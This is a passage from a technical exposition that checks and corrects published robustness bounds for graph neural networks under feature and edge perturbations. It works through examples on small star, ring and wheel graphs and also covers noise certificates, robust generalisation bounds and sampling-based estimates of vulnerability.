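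The derivation assumes that the edges and the set of nodes stay the same, and that no node's feature vector moves by more than ε, though any number of these vectors may change. It also assumes that the network's weights stay the same, so the bound covers evasion attacks, which alter the data given to a trained network. It doesn't cover poisoning attacks, which alter the data before training and so change the weights, although Abbahaddou and colleagues include one in their experiments.

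Altering a photograph affects only the prediction for that photograph, but editing one node in a graph can change the prediction for another, as in the earlier chain of three papers. A description of an attacker on a graph therefore has to specify which nodes the attacker controls as well as ε.

### Distance, vulnerability and (ε, γ)-robustness

Abbahaddou and colleagues measure the distance between a graph (A, X) and an altered version (Ã, X̃) as

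min over P of [ α · ‖A − PÃPᵀ‖₂ + β · ‖X − PX̃‖₂ ]

Here ‖·‖₂ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. P is a permutation matrix that renumbers the nodes so that the two graphs match as closely as possible. For feature attacks, α = 0 and β = 1.

Taken literally, this formula is too generous for feature attacks. With α = 0, an attacker could swap the features of two papers at no cost, since renumbering the nodes would undo the swap in X. The predictions could still change, because the two papers have different neighbours. When Abbahaddou and colleagues estimate vulnerability, they drop the renumbering and use the largest change at any one node. With Euclidean lengths, the budget is then

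‖X̃ᵤ − Xᵤ‖₂ ≤ ε for every node u

where Xᵤ is row u of X. Every change with a spectral norm of at most ε also meets this limit, because no row of a matrix is longer than the matrix's spectral norm. The reverse isn't true. If all 2,708 papers in Cora move by ε in the same direction, the spectral norm of the change is √2,708 · ε, or about 52ε.

In symbols, expected vulnerability is

Adv[f] = P[ D( f(A, X̃), f(A, X) ) > τ ]

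D is a distance between outputs, (A, X) comes from the data, and X̃ lies within the budget. The definition doesn't state a distribution for X̃, so it could also mean the share of graphs for which some harmful X̃ exists, which would be a worst-case measure. The estimation procedure draws X̃ uniformly from the budget, so the intended measure is average-case.

The threshold τ in the bound is a distance between outputs. The derivation requires these outputs to vary continuously, as logits and probabilities do but predicted labels do not. Abbahaddou and colleagues describe τ, for node classification, as setting how many nodes an attack must flip, but the distance needed to change a label differs from node to node. A node whose top two probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49 can change its label after a move of only 0.014, while a node with 0.90 and 0.05 needs a move of at least 0.60.

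A model is (ε, γ)-robust if its expected vulnerability at budget ε is at most γ. For example, if γ = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and τ = 0.5, at most 5% of random perturbations that move each node by up to 0.1 shift the output by more than 0.5. The full notation also includes the two distances but not τ, which is needed to interpret γ.

### The change at one node through one layer

Let δᵤ(ℓ) be the Euclidean length of the change at node u after ℓ layers. Before the first layer, δᵤ(0) ≤ ε. For a single node, the GCN layer is

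hᵤ(ℓ) = φ( Σᵥ Âᵤᵥ · hᵥ(ℓ−1) · W_ℓ )

The sum runs over u and its neighbours. As before, Âᵤᵥ = 1/√(cᵤcᵥ), where cᵤ is the number of neighbours of u plus one. To bound δᵤ(ℓ), we subtract the layer's output on the original features from its output on the altered ones. The bound then follows from three facts.

1. The activation φ is 1-Lipschitz, as ReLU is, so it can't lengthen the difference. A bias term, if there is one, cancels in the subtraction.
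2. The length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths. The entries of Â are never negative, so they can stand in front as plain weights.
3. Multiplying a vector by W_ℓ lengthens it by at most the spectral norm ‖W_ℓ‖₂.

Together they give

δᵤ(ℓ) ≤ ‖W_ℓ‖₂ · Σᵥ Âᵤᵥ · δᵥ(ℓ−1)

The final softmax acts on a node's whole row of logits instead of on each logit separately, so it has to be checked separately. It is 1/2-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm, as *Reinforcement Learning for Global-Local Control of Dynamic Networks* (2026) notes. The inequality therefore still holds after the softmax, and the bound on the probabilities is half the bound on the logits.

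The inequality is exact only when the changes at all the neighbours point the same way, W_ℓ stretches that direction the most, and the activation passes the change on in full. An attacker who controls every node can meet the first condition by adding the same vector to all of them. Independent random changes partly cancel, so the bound is usually much too high for them.

### Several layers and the sum of normalised walks

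For two layers, apply the inequality to node u and then to each of its neighbours:

δᵤ(2) ≤ ‖W₂‖₂ · ‖W₁‖₂ · Σᵥ Âᵤᵥ Σ_z Âᵥ_z · δ_z(0)

The double sum adds up every route of two steps from u through v to z. For each pair of nodes u and z, the total weight of these routes is the corresponding entry of the matrix Â². The pattern continues for L layers, and since no δ_z(0) exceeds ε,

δᵤ(L) ≤ ‖W₁‖₂ · … · ‖W_L‖₂ · ε · ŵᵤ

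where ŵᵤ is the sum of row u of Âᴸ. Abbahaddou and colleagues call it the sum of normalised walks. A walk is a sequence of steps along edges or self-loops, and its weight is the product of the entries of Â along the way. The bound thus separates what training controls, the weight norms, from what the graph fixes, the walk sum. The models in their experiments also have a small ordinary network after the two GCN layers, and a bound for those models has to include its weight norms in the product.

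If the attacker controls only some of the nodes, we can add up only those nodes' entries in row u. In the chain of three papers, the entry of Â² for papers 3 and 1 is 0.167, so somebody who can edit only paper 1 can move paper 3's output by at most 0.167ε times the weight norms. As Abbahaddou and colleagues point out, their bound also applies to attacks on a subset of nodes, but the full row sum can greatly overestimate the effect of such an attack.

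The same method works for other graph networks. *Stability of Flow Models for Graph Signals* (2026) also starts from a 1-Lipschitz activation and multiplies one constant per layer. It measures the change at all nodes together with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For a GCN, the resulting bound doesn't depend on the graph, because the largest eigenvalue of Â is 1 for every graph and the total change therefore grows by at most a factor of ‖W_ℓ‖₂ in each layer. Walk sums appear only because the budget and the output are both measured node by node.

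### From the largest change to a probability

The results so far hold for every perturbation in the budget and involve no probability. Markov's inequality connects them to expected vulnerability. If a quantity is never negative and has mean m, it exceeds any τ > 0 with probability at most m/τ. For instance, if the output moves by 0.1 on average, it moves by more than 0.5 at most 20% of the time.

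Let the output distance D be the largest change at any node. Its mean can't be greater than its maximum, so

Adv[f] ≤ (mean of D)/τ ≤ γ, where γ = ‖W₁‖₂ · … · ‖W_L‖₂ · ε · ŵ / τ

and ŵ is the largest walk sum of any node. If the data contain many graphs, ŵ is different for each, and the average over the graphs takes its place. The bound is useful only if γ is below 1, since every probability is.

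Replacing the mean with the maximum makes the resulting γ independent of how the perturbations are distributed. γ would be the same for uniform noise, Gaussian noise cut off at ε, or perturbations chosen by an attacker.

### The norms in the published theorem

The published theorem has two versions. One measures the output in the ∞-norm, and its bound contains the product of ‖W‖_∞ and the largest walk sum. The other uses the 1-norm, and its bound contains the product of ‖W‖₁ and the sum of ŵᵤ over all nodes. Neither version uses spectral norms, but the proof begins with them at a single node, then switches to the ∞-norm and 1-norm when it combines the nodes, without explaining the change.

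Both versions can be justified, but each requires its own way of measuring the change at a node:

| Weight norm | What it is | Change at each node |
|---|---|---|
| ‖W‖₂ | Largest factor by which W stretches a vector | Euclidean length |
| ‖W‖_∞ | Largest sum of absolute values in a row of W | Sum of the absolute changes in its features |
| ‖W‖₁ | Largest sum of absolute values in a column of W | Largest change in any one feature |

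In an appendix, Abbahaddou and colleagues note the match in the second row. But their experiments estimate vulnerability with Euclidean lengths, for which the ∞-norm bound can fail. For example, a layer might add up the four positive features of a single node with no neighbours. W is then a column of four 1s, so ‖W‖_∞ = 1. If each feature rises by ε/2, the change has Euclidean length ε, but the output rises by 2ε. The spectral norm of W is 2, so the version derived above gives the correct limit.

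The argument for orthonormal weights also depends on the choice of norm, since these weights have a spectral norm of 1 but can have a larger 1-norm or ∞-norm.

### A star and a ring

Two ten-node graphs show how the walk sum behaves for a two-layer network. The first is a star, in which one centre node is linked to nine leaves and the leaves are not linked to one another. The second is a ring, in which every node has two neighbours.

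Counting self-loops, c is 10 for the star's centre and 2 for each leaf. The entries of Â are

- 1/10 from the centre to itself,
- 1/√20, about 0.224, between the centre and each leaf,
- 1/2 from each leaf to itself.

The centre's row in Â therefore adds up to 0.1 + 9 × 0.224 = 2.11, and each leaf's row to 0.72. A second step gives the row sums of Â²:

centre: 0.1 × 2.11 + 9 × 0.224 × 0.72 = 1.67

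leaf: 0.224 × 2.11 + 0.5 × 0.72 = 0.83

In the ring, c = 3 at every node, so each row of Â has three entries of 1/3 and sums to 1. The rows of Â² and all higher powers also sum to 1.

Suppose the weight matrices have spectral norms of 1.2 and 1.5, ε = 0.1 and τ = 0.5. In the star, no output moves by more than 1.2 × 1.5 × 0.1 × 1.67 = 0.30, so γ = 0.30/0.5 = 0.60. In the ring, no output moves by more than 0.18, so γ = 0.36. The true vulnerability is zero in both graphs because no output moves by as much as τ.

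The output can change by the full factor of 1.67 given by the walk sum. If each node has one positive feature and both weights are 1, raising every feature by 0.1 moves the centre's output by exactly 0.167.

The entries of Â² also show how much each node contributes to the centre's exposure. The centre's own features account for 0.46 of the 1.67, and each leaf's features account for 0.134. An attacker who controls all nine leaves can therefore move the centre's output about 2.6 times as far as one who controls only the centre. In the ring, a node's own features account for a third of the total.

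These numbers depend on two details that the published text gives inconsistently. One is the self-loops, which the proof includes but the main text's formula omits. Without them, every row of the star's squared matrix sums to 1, and the difference between the star and the ring disappears.

The theorem also refers to walks of length L − 1, whereas L layers apply Â L times. For a three-layer network on the star, the largest walk sum is 1.85 with three steps and 1.67 with two. If length means the number of steps, the printed bound would be too low, and the example with positive features and weights of 1 would exceed it.

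### Whether denser graphs are more exposed

Abbahaddou and colleagues interpret the bound as showing that feature attacks are more effective in dense graphs, because a change can spread along more walks. They say that sparser graphs tend to have lower walk sums. Abbahaddou repeats this interpretation in *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2025).

In a graph where every node has k neighbours, such as a ring, each row of Â has k + 1 entries of 1/(k + 1), so the walk sum is 1 whatever k is. More edges create more walks, but the normalisation gives each walk less weight, and in a regular graph the two effects cancel exactly. Here are six ten-node graphs with self-loops, each used with a two-layer network. The wheel is the star with its leaves joined in a ring.

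| Graph | Edges | Largest walk sum | Total over all nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edges | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Star | 9 | 1.67 | 9.17 |
| Path | 9 | 1.06 | 9.96 |
| Ring | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Wheel | 18 | 1.44 | 9.74 |
| Every pair linked | 45 | 1 | 10 |

The star and the path have the same number of edges but very different largest walk sums. Joining the star's leaves doubles the number of edges and lowers the largest walk sum from 1.67 to 1.44. The graph with no edges and the graph with every possible edge have the same largest walk sum.

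Uneven degrees explain the differences. Imagine a walker who starts at node u and at each step either stays or moves to a neighbour, with equal probability for each option. Rearranging the product of the entries of Â gives

ŵᵤ = average of √(cᵤ/cᵥ), where v is the node the walker reaches after L steps

A walker that starts at the star's centre is back there after two steps with probability 0.46 and at a leaf with probability 0.54. The average is 0.46 × 1 + 0.54 × √(10/2) = 1.67, as before. A node has a high walk sum when it has many more neighbours than the nodes around it. No walk sum can exceed √(c_max/c_min), where c_max and c_min are the largest and smallest values of c in the graph. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bounds for Graph Convolutional Networks on Inductive Node Classification* (2025) also uses the largest and smallest degrees, to bound the Frobenius norm of the normalised adjacency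 matrix.

In the version of the theorem that adds up the walk sums of all nodes, the total is at most n because the largest eigenvalue of Â is 1. Regular graphs reach n exactly. Uneven degrees lower the total but raise the largest walk sum, so neither version of the theorem depends on density alone. They make a few well-connected nodes more exposed and many poorly connected nodes less exposed.

Density can even improve robustness if the attacker controls just one node. In a two-layer network with weights of 1, changing one node's feature by ε moves that node's own output by up to ε/3 in the ring. When every pair of nodes has a link, the same change reaches more nodes but moves each output by at most ε/10.

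The claim about density applies to networks that sum neighbours' features without dividing, such as the graph isomorphism network (GIN). For GIN, the derivation uses A + I in place of Â, where I adds the self-loops. The largest row sum for two layers is then 9 for the ring, 28 for the star and 100 for the graph with every pair linked. In a regular graph it is (k + 1)ᴸ, which rises quickly with the number of neighbours k. A lemma in *Graph Representational Learning* (2025) has a similar factor that grows with the maximum degree in every layer, although it bounds the size of the outputs rather than their change.

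Abbahaddou and colleagues' own GIN bound is

γ = ‖W₁‖_∞ · … · ‖W_L‖_∞ · (B · L · Δ + ε)/τ

where B limits the size of the features and Δ is the maximum degree. It stays above zero even when ε = 0 and nothing has changed, because the proof replaces each neighbour's change with the limit B on its size. The (A + I)ᴸ version shrinks to zero with ε, so it is the better choice for small budgets.

### Attacks on the edges

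For attacks that change the normalised adjacency matrix by at most ε in spectral norm but don't change the features, Abbahaddou and colleagues obtain γ = M · ‖X‖₂ · ε · (1 + L · M)/τ, where M is the product of the layers' spectral norms. The proof assumes that the norms after the first layer are at least 1. This bound contains M squared, whereas a related theorem in *Graph Neural Networks Are Not Continuous Across Graph Resolutions* (2026) counts each layer's weights at most once, so its bound grows much more slowly when the weights are large.

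## Checking what the bound guarantees

The bound on expected vulnerability is a probability, but most of its content comes from a step that involves no probability. For any perturbation within the budget, no node's output can move by more than

M = ‖W₁‖₂ · … · ‖W_L‖₂ · ε · ŵ

Markov's inequality then divides this limit by the threshold τ, which gives γ = M/τ.

### What Markov's inequality adds

If γ is below 1, M is below τ, so no perturbation can move an output by more than τ and the vulnerability is zero. If γ is 1 or more, the bound is uninformative. For a single graph, γ is therefore never a useful estimate of how often perturbations succeed.

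The ten-node star shows both cases. With two layers, weight norms of 1 and τ = 0.5, the largest walk sum is 1.67.

| ε | Largest possible movement M | γ | What follows for the vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.33 | It is zero |
| 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.97 | It is zero |
| 0.31 | 0.52 | 1.03 | Nothing |
| 1 | 1.67 | 3.3 | Nothing |

Somebody who reads γ = 0.33 as a probability might conclude that up to a third of perturbations succeed, when in fact none can.

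With many graphs, γ can fall below 1 even though some graphs are exposed. Suppose 90% of the graphs are rings and 10% are stars, and ε = 0.4. M is 0.4 for a ring and 0.67 for a star, so the average is 0.43 and γ is 0.85. We can get a tighter bound by counting the graphs whose M exceeds τ. Only the stars do, so the vulnerability is at most 10%. The fraction found by counting is never larger than γ, and it doesn't need Markov's inequality.

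Abbahaddou and colleagues conclude that their bound is tight. They plotted it for Cora at ε = 0.1, next to a sampled estimate of the vulnerability, over a range of thresholds τ. They expressed τ as a fraction of its maximum, 2√n, which is about 104 for Cora. At half that maximum, a network with M = 1 has a γ of only 0.02. The bound and the estimate are close there because both are near zero, which is weak evidence that the bound is tight.

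Markov's inequality would be more useful if we applied it to the actual mean under random noise instead of the maximum. To see how much difference this makes, we return to the star at ε = 1 and give each node 1,433 features and seven outputs, as in Cora. We leave out the activation function, so the network is linear, and assume the noise is independent between nodes and has no preferred direction.

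Two effects now shrink the movement. Independent changes at different nodes partly cancel, so the mean squared movement depends on the squares of the entries of Â², which add up to 1.53 over the whole star. The weights also pass on at most seven of the 1,433 feature directions, or 7/1,433 of the squared length on average. The squared movements of all ten nodes therefore add up to at most

1.53 × 7/1,433 = 0.0075

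on average. Markov's inequality for the squared movement gives a probability of at most 0.0075/0.5², or 3%, that any node moves by more than 0.5. The published formula gives 3.3 for the same case. The 3% figure applies only to random noise, since an attacker can still move the centre by up to 1.67 if the weights allow it.

### Whether expected robustness implies worst-case robustness

Abbahaddou and colleagues state in Lemma 3.2 that an (ε, γ)-robust function is also worst-case robust with the same ε and γ. They argue that the worst-case perturbations are a subset of all perturbations within the budget, so the vulnerability on this subset can't exceed the vulnerability on the whole budget.

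This doesn't follow if vulnerability is an average over random perturbations. The perturbations that succeed may be a tiny fraction of those the budget allows, but an attacker chooses only from that fraction.

A single node with no neighbours is a counterexample. Suppose it has 1,433 features and one output, w·x, where w has length 1, and let ε = 1 and τ = 0.5. An attacker who moves x along w can change the output by almost 1. By the formula that Sutton and colleagues proved for flat boundaries, noise drawn uniformly from the ball of radius ε changes the output by more than 0.5 with probability below 10⁻⁸⁹. The function is therefore (ε, γ)-robust with γ = 10⁻⁸⁹, even though an attacker can always change the output by more than τ.

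Whether the lemma holds depends on which of the paper's two definitions we use. Equation 2 gives the original definition. If we read it as the share of graphs for which some harmful perturbation exists, the lemma is true, but only because the vulnerability is already a worst-case measure.

Equation 6 averages over randomly drawn perturbations as well as graphs. Abbahaddou and colleagues call it equivalent to the earlier equation, but in the single-node example the earlier equation gives 1 under this reading, while Equation 6 gives less than 10⁻⁸⁹.

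They also suggest that adjusting τ can isolate the worst-case examples. Raising τ to 0.9 in the example leaves only perturbations that point almost exactly along w. But these are even rarer, with a probability below 1 in 10⁵¹⁶, so the average becomes an even worse guide to what an attacker can do.

This objection does not apply to the theorem. Its proof bounds the movement for every perturbation before introducing probability, so Abbahaddou and colleagues are right that their theoretical analysis also covers worst-case attacks. If γ is below 1 for a particular graph, and the norms match the budget, no attacker can move any output by more than γτ. A low vulnerability estimated from random samples does not guarantee this.

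### A bound for graph isomorphism networks that vanishes at zero

Each layer of a graph isomorphism network (GIN) ends in a small neural network. If that network magnifies changes by at most t_ℓ in layer ℓ, the change at node u satisfies

δᵤ(ℓ) ≤ t_ℓ · ( δᵤ(ℓ−1) + Σᵥ δᵥ(ℓ−1) )

where the sum runs over the neighbours of u. The published bound stays positive at ε = 0 because its proof replaces each change in this sum with B, the limit on feature size.

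If we keep the neighbours' changes and apply the inequality once per layer, we get

δᵤ(L) ≤ t₁ · … · t_L · ε · aᵤ

where aᵤ is the sum of row u of (A + I)ᴸ. It is at most (Δ + 1)ᴸ, where Δ is the maximum degree. Dividing the largest such limit by τ gives a γ that is proportional to ε.

For a two-layer GIN on the star, with t₁ = t₂ = 1, B = 1 and τ = 0.5, the two versions give:

| ε | Published γ | Corrected γ |
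|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 36.02 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 36.2 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 38 | 56 |

Only the corrected bound ever falls below 1 here. The published bound is smaller at ε = 1, but it isn't always valid, because the theorem defines B as a bound on the input features, while the proof uses B for the largest bound in any layer. Adding neighbours' features together can make the hidden values much larger than the inputs.

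The published limit fails on a graph of ten nodes with every pair linked, one feature per node, all features equal to zero, and weights of 1. Raising every feature by 0.3 raises every node's value to 3 after one layer and 30 after two. The altered feature matrix has a spectral norm of 0.95, so B = 1 is a valid bound on the inputs. The published limit on the change in a node's value is then 1 × 2 × 9 + 0.3 = 18.3, below the actual change of 30. The corrected limit is 0.3 × 100 = 30, which matches the actual change.

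### Orthonormal weights and the theorem's norms

Abbahaddou and colleagues use their theorem to argue for orthonormal weight matrices, whose columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. This property fixes the spectral norm at 1, but it doesn't fix the ∞-norm or 1-norm, which the published theorem uses.

For example, a 4 × 4 matrix can be orthonormal with every entry equal to 0.5 or −0.5. Its spectral norm is 1, but the absolute values in each row sum to 2, so its ∞-norm is 2. With two such layers, replacing spectral norms with ∞-norms multiplies the bound by 4. For the star at ε = 0.1, γ rises from 0.33 to 1.33, which makes the bound uninformative.

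The ∞-norm of an orthonormal matrix with 16 columns can be as high as √16 = 4, and the 1-norm can reach √1,433, about 38, in a first layer with 1,433 input features. The spectral version of the bound avoids this problem because the spectral norm of an orthonormal matrix is always 1.

Orthonormal weights don't minimise the bound either. If a weight matrix is 0.1 times the identity, the nearest orthonormal matrix is the identity, and all three of its norms are ten times as large. The case for orthonormality therefore also depends on the network's need to preserve enough of the signal to classify well. All-zero weights, for example, would make γ zero but leave the network unable to tell inputs apart.

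A difference in γ between two networks can also reflect the scale of their outputs instead of their robustness. In a two-layer ReLU network without biases, dividing both weight matrices by 10 divides every logit by 100. The predictions and the perturbations needed to change them stay the same, but γ falls by a factor of 100 if τ is a threshold on the logits.

### When a node's label is safe

To get a condition on labels, we can replace τ with the gap between a node's two highest logits. The logits of node u move by a Euclidean length of at most ‖W₁‖₂ · … · ‖W_L‖₂ · ŵᵤ · ε. The difference between any two of them changes by at most √2 times as much, as in Tsuzuku and colleagues' certificate for ordinary networks. The label of node u therefore can't change if

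gapᵤ > √2 · ‖W₁‖₂ · … · ‖W_L‖₂ · ŵᵤ · ε

With weight norms of 1, this simplifies to a gap above √2 · ŵᵤ · ε. At ε = 0.1, the centre of the star must have a gap of more than 0.236, and each leaf must have more than 0.118. Unlike γ, this test doesn't depend on the scale of the weights, because both sides scale together. It also checks each node separately, and the share of nodes that are correctly classified and pass is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

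The difference from the original bound can be large. Suppose every node of the star has the features (1.12, 1.00), both weight matrices are the identity, and the two outputs are the scores for two classes. The classifier puts every node in the first class, with a gap between the scores of 0.2 at the centre and 0.1 at each leaf. If an attacker changes every node's features to (1.05, 1.07), each node's features move by 0.099, which is within a budget of 0.1, and all ten labels change.

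For the same network and budget, γ is 0.33 at τ = 0.5, and the expected vulnerability is zero. Both figures are correct, since the centre's output moves by only 0.165 and the leaves' outputs by less. The failure is not counted because the threshold is too large. A smaller τ would help for this graph, but no single τ suits nodes with very different gaps.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The product of the weight norms is often a loose bound, so many nodes that fail the test may still be safe. If the attacker controls only the star's leaves, only their entries in Â² count. For the centre, these add up to 1.21, which lowers its required gap from 0.236 to 0.171.

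### Certificates for noisy features

Node features often contain measurement noise even without an attack. *Robustness and Generalization in Uncertainty-Aware Message Passing Neural Networks* (Chernikova, Laber and colleagues, 2026) derives certificates that combine this noise with a worst-case perturbation. It treats the features as normally distributed and tracks their means and covariances through the network.

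Mixing neighbours' features and multiplying by a weight matrix are linear operations, so their effect on the moments is exact. If S is the matrix that does the mixing, for example, a covariance matrix Σ between nodes becomes SΣSᵀ. Activation functions need an approximation. For an input with mean μ and variance v, the second-order approximation to the mean of the output is

φ(μ) + ½ · φ″(μ) · v

ReLU has no derivative at zero, so they replace it with a smooth curve.

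At the end, each node has an approximate mean and covariance for its logits. Let m be the mean gap between the true class and one rival, and s the standard deviation of that gap. If the network's Lipschitz constant is C, a perturbation of length ε lowers the gap by at most √2 · C · ε, whatever the noise turns out to be. Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided relative of Markov's, then limits the probability that the rival wins to

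s² / ( s² + (m − √2 · C · ε)² )

provided that m is larger than √2 · C · ε. Setting this to an acceptable probability δ′ and solving for ε gives the certified radius:

ε = ( m − s · √((1 − δ′)/δ′) ) / (√2 · C)

The node's radius is the smallest radius over all rival classes. It depends on probability in a way that γ does not, because it grows as s shrinks. The probability is only over the noise, so the guarantee holds even against an attacker who sees the noisy features before attacking.

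Cantelli's inequality holds for any distribution, so the bound it gives is conservative. Chernikova and colleagues allow a total error probability of 5% and divide it equally among the classes. With seven classes, δ′ is 0.7%, and the mean gap must exceed 11.8 standard deviations for the radius to be positive. With m = 5 and C = 4, for example, a node has a certified radius of 0.26 when s = 0.3 and none when s = 0.5. If the gap were normally distributed, a mean gap of 2.45 standard deviations would be enough for a positive radius.

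The Lipschitz constant then shrinks whatever radius is left. These are the results for three-layer GCNs on Cora, among nodes that the network classified correctly:

| Activation function | Upper bound on C | Nodes with a positive radius |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 507 | 72% |
| GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) | 2,351 | 68% |
| tanh | 8,258 | 63% |
| Sigmoid | 46,994 | 57% |

For ReLU, even a mean gap of 10 with no noise would give a radius of only 0.014. Chernikova and colleagues interpret the larger radii for ReLU as greater robustness. But C is a product of per-layer limits, so part of the difference may come from how loose that product is for each network.

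Across seven real graphs and a range of models, the method certified an average of 49% to 56% of nodes, depending on how it estimated the moments. Individual results ranged from 8% for one model on the Chameleon graph to 100% for one on Wisconsin. Randomized smoothing certified 99%, although its certificates apply to a smoothed version of the classifier. The new method's main advantage is speed on small graphs, where it took 2 to 27 seconds, while smoothing took about 574 seconds on average. On large graphs, only the simplest approximation was faster than smoothing.

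The approximate moments also weaken the guarantee. Cantelli's inequality requires the true mean and variance, but a Taylor approximation can overestimate or underestimate them. Chernikova and colleagues compared their approximations with the moments of 10,000 random samples and found that second-order approximations were not always more accurate than first-order ones. On the Wisconsin graph with a two-layer ReLU network, the second-order error was between 3.1 and 3.6, compared with 2.2 for first order. Without a limit on the approximation error, the 5% figure is an estimate rather than a proven maximum.

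The budget is also narrower than the one in the bound on expected vulnerability. The Lipschitz constant C applies to the total length of the change across the graph, so the radius fits an attacker who edits one node. If the attacker can change every paper in Cora, the certificate covers a budget per node that is about 52 times smaller.

### Robust error on unseen graphs

The guarantees so far concern a given graph. Anyone deploying a graph classifier also needs to know whether robustness measured on the training graphs carries over to new ones. Robust generalisation bounds address this question. They are probabilistic because the training graphs are chosen at random, but they still assume worst-case attacks.

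Liang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks*, consider networks that assign a whole graph to one of K classes. They define a graph's robust margin as the true class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, at the lowest value an attacker can force. The attacker may move each node's features by up to ε and rewire the edges in any way. A graph counts as a robust error if this margin is zero or less.

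For a GCN with L layers and m training graphs, their result has the form

robust error on new graphs ≤ share of training graphs with robust margin at most θ + a constant × √( [ L² · K · (B + ε)² · P² · S + ln(mL/q) ] / (θ² · m) )

B is an upper limit on the length of each node's feature vector, P is the product of the layers' spectral norms, and S is the sum of ‖W‖_F²/‖W‖₂² over the layers, where ‖W‖_F is the Frobenius norm. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − q over the choice of training graphs. The threshold θ is a safety margin we can choose. A larger θ shrinks the second term but makes more training graphs count as errors.

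The proof uses the PAC-Bayesian method, which is based on the effect of random changes to a network's weights. If small changes barely alter the robust margins, the network's performance doesn't depend on weights finely tuned to the training graphs, so it should carry over to new graphs. The bound also depends on the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of altered weights is from one chosen before training. A smaller divergence gives a better bound.

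The attack budget has only a mild effect on the second term. With B = 1, a budget of 0.1 increases its main part by 10%. Sun and Lin (2024), in *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization Bounds for Graph Neural Network*, found the same factor of B + ε in an earlier bound. They conclude that a network can generalise about as well under attack as without one if ε is smaller than the node features. But this concerns only how much worse a network does on new graphs than on training graphs, and a network that fails under attack on every training graph cannot do worse on new ones.

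Arbitrary changes to the edges don't affect the second term, because the spectral norm of Â is at most 1 for every graph. They increase the first term, the robust error on the training graphs. Measuring that error requires finding the worst attack on each graph, which an ordinary attack may miss. If it does, the measured error is too low and the bound computed from it is no longer valid.

Sun and Lin's bound contains the factor h · ln(Lh), where L is the number of layers and h is the largest number of units in any layer. Liang and colleagues' bound has K, the number of classes, in its place. For two classes, three layers and at most 64 units per layer, this factor falls from about 336 to 2. If the constants in the two bounds were equal, the second term would be about 13 times smaller in Liang and colleagues' bound.

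The argument for this improvement has two gaps that a complete proof would have to close. Liang and colleagues observe that the output has only K entries, so to first order it responds to at most K directions of change in each weight matrix. They then set the change in the output equal to its first-order approximation, but a network with several layers isn't linear in its weights. If the output is w₁ · w₂ and both weights rise from 1 to 2, the output rises by 3, while the approximation gives 2. The K directions also differ from graph to graph, but the method requires a single distribution of weight changes for all graphs.

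Even if the improvement holds, the bound is far from practical. For a three-layer GCN with 16 units per layer, two classes and orthonormal weights, the second term is about 1.6 on the 1,113 graphs of PROTEINS, a standard dataset. This calculation uses B = 1, ε = 0.1, θ = 0.5 and q = 0.05, and sets the constant to 1. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing here. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 300,000 training graphs, and more with the constants in the proof, which are much larger than 1. The bound is more useful for showing which quantities matter, such as the weight norms, than for certifying a deployed model.

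### Robust error on unseen nodes

Node classification needs a different analysis because the training examples are nodes of the same graph and aren't independent. *Towards Generalization Bounds of GCNs for Adversarially Robust Node Classification* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses transductive Rademacher complexity. In the transductive setting, the network sees the whole graph during training but only some of the labels, as in Kipf and Welling's experiments on Cora. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of networks can fit random labels. A class that fits them easily can also match the training labels by chance, so its training error is a less reliable estimate of its error on the remaining nodes.

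*Adversarial Robust Generalization of Graph Neural Networks* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) bounds the gap between training and test performance by counting how many representative networks it takes to approximate every network in the class. A smaller count gives a tighter bound. Because an attack on one node can affect many predictions, the paper does this count for the entire perturbed feature matrix. The bound covers several kinds of graph network, and the paper uses it to identify aspects of the architecture that influence the gap.

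Chernikova and colleagues apply a similar covering argument to noisy features, without an attacker, and compare the resulting bound with measurements. On Cora, the measured distance between the training and test loss distributions was 6.0, and the bound was 433. For the six other real graphs, the bound was about 13 to 87 times the measured distance.

Part of the looseness comes from how the bound handles dependence between nodes. It contains the factor √(χ/N), where N is the number of training nodes and χ is the number of groups needed to split them so that no group contains two dependent nodes. In the experiments, χ equals N, which allows every node to depend on every other. The factor is then 1, so labelling more nodes does not by itself tighten the bound.

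## Estimating a graph model's vulnerability by sampling

The bounds only give an upper limit on a model's expected vulnerability. To estimate the vulnerability itself, Abbahaddou and colleagues add random perturbations to the node features and count how often the model's output moves by more than τ. This only requires running the model, so it works for any architecture. They propose it as a "security checkpoint" to use alongside existing tests.

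### The algorithm and its settings

For a graph with n nodes and d features per node, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a radius r between 0 and ε, with density (d/ε) · (r/ε)^(d−1). This will be the length of the longest perturbation at any node.
2. Pick one node at random and give its perturbation the length r. For every other node, draw a length between 0 and r from the same density, with r in place of ε.
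3. Choose a direction for each node's perturbation. To do this, cut the interval from 0 to 1 at d − 1 random points, which leaves d pieces. Each feature changes by the node's length times the square root of one piece, with a random sign.
4. Add the perturbations to X, run the model, and measure the distance between the new output and the original one.
5. Count the draw if this distance exceeds τ.
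6. Repeat, divide the count by the number of draws, and average the result over all graphs in the dataset.

Step 3 can be illustrated with a node that has four features and a perturbation of length 10. If the pieces are 0.50, 0.25, 0.16 and 0.09, the features change by 7.07, 5, 4 and 3, up to sign. The squares of these changes add up to 100, the square of the perturbation's length.

Abbahaddou and colleagues used the Euclidean norm, ε = 10 and 100 draws per graph. They measured the output distance as the spectral norm of the change in the output matrix, which has one row per node and one column per class. They divided this distance by 2√n to make it lie between 0 and 1. The threshold τ becomes t = τ/(2√n) on this scale.

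An attack can do a lot of damage without moving the output by more than t. When the outputs are softmax probabilities, one node's row can change by at most √2, so the output can move by more than t only if more than a fraction 2t² of the nodes' rows change. On Cora, exceeding t = 0.1 requires changes to the rows of at least 55 papers, and exceeding t = 0.5 requires changes to over half of them. Flipping a single paper's prediction from complete certainty in one class to complete certainty in another moves the output by only 0.014.

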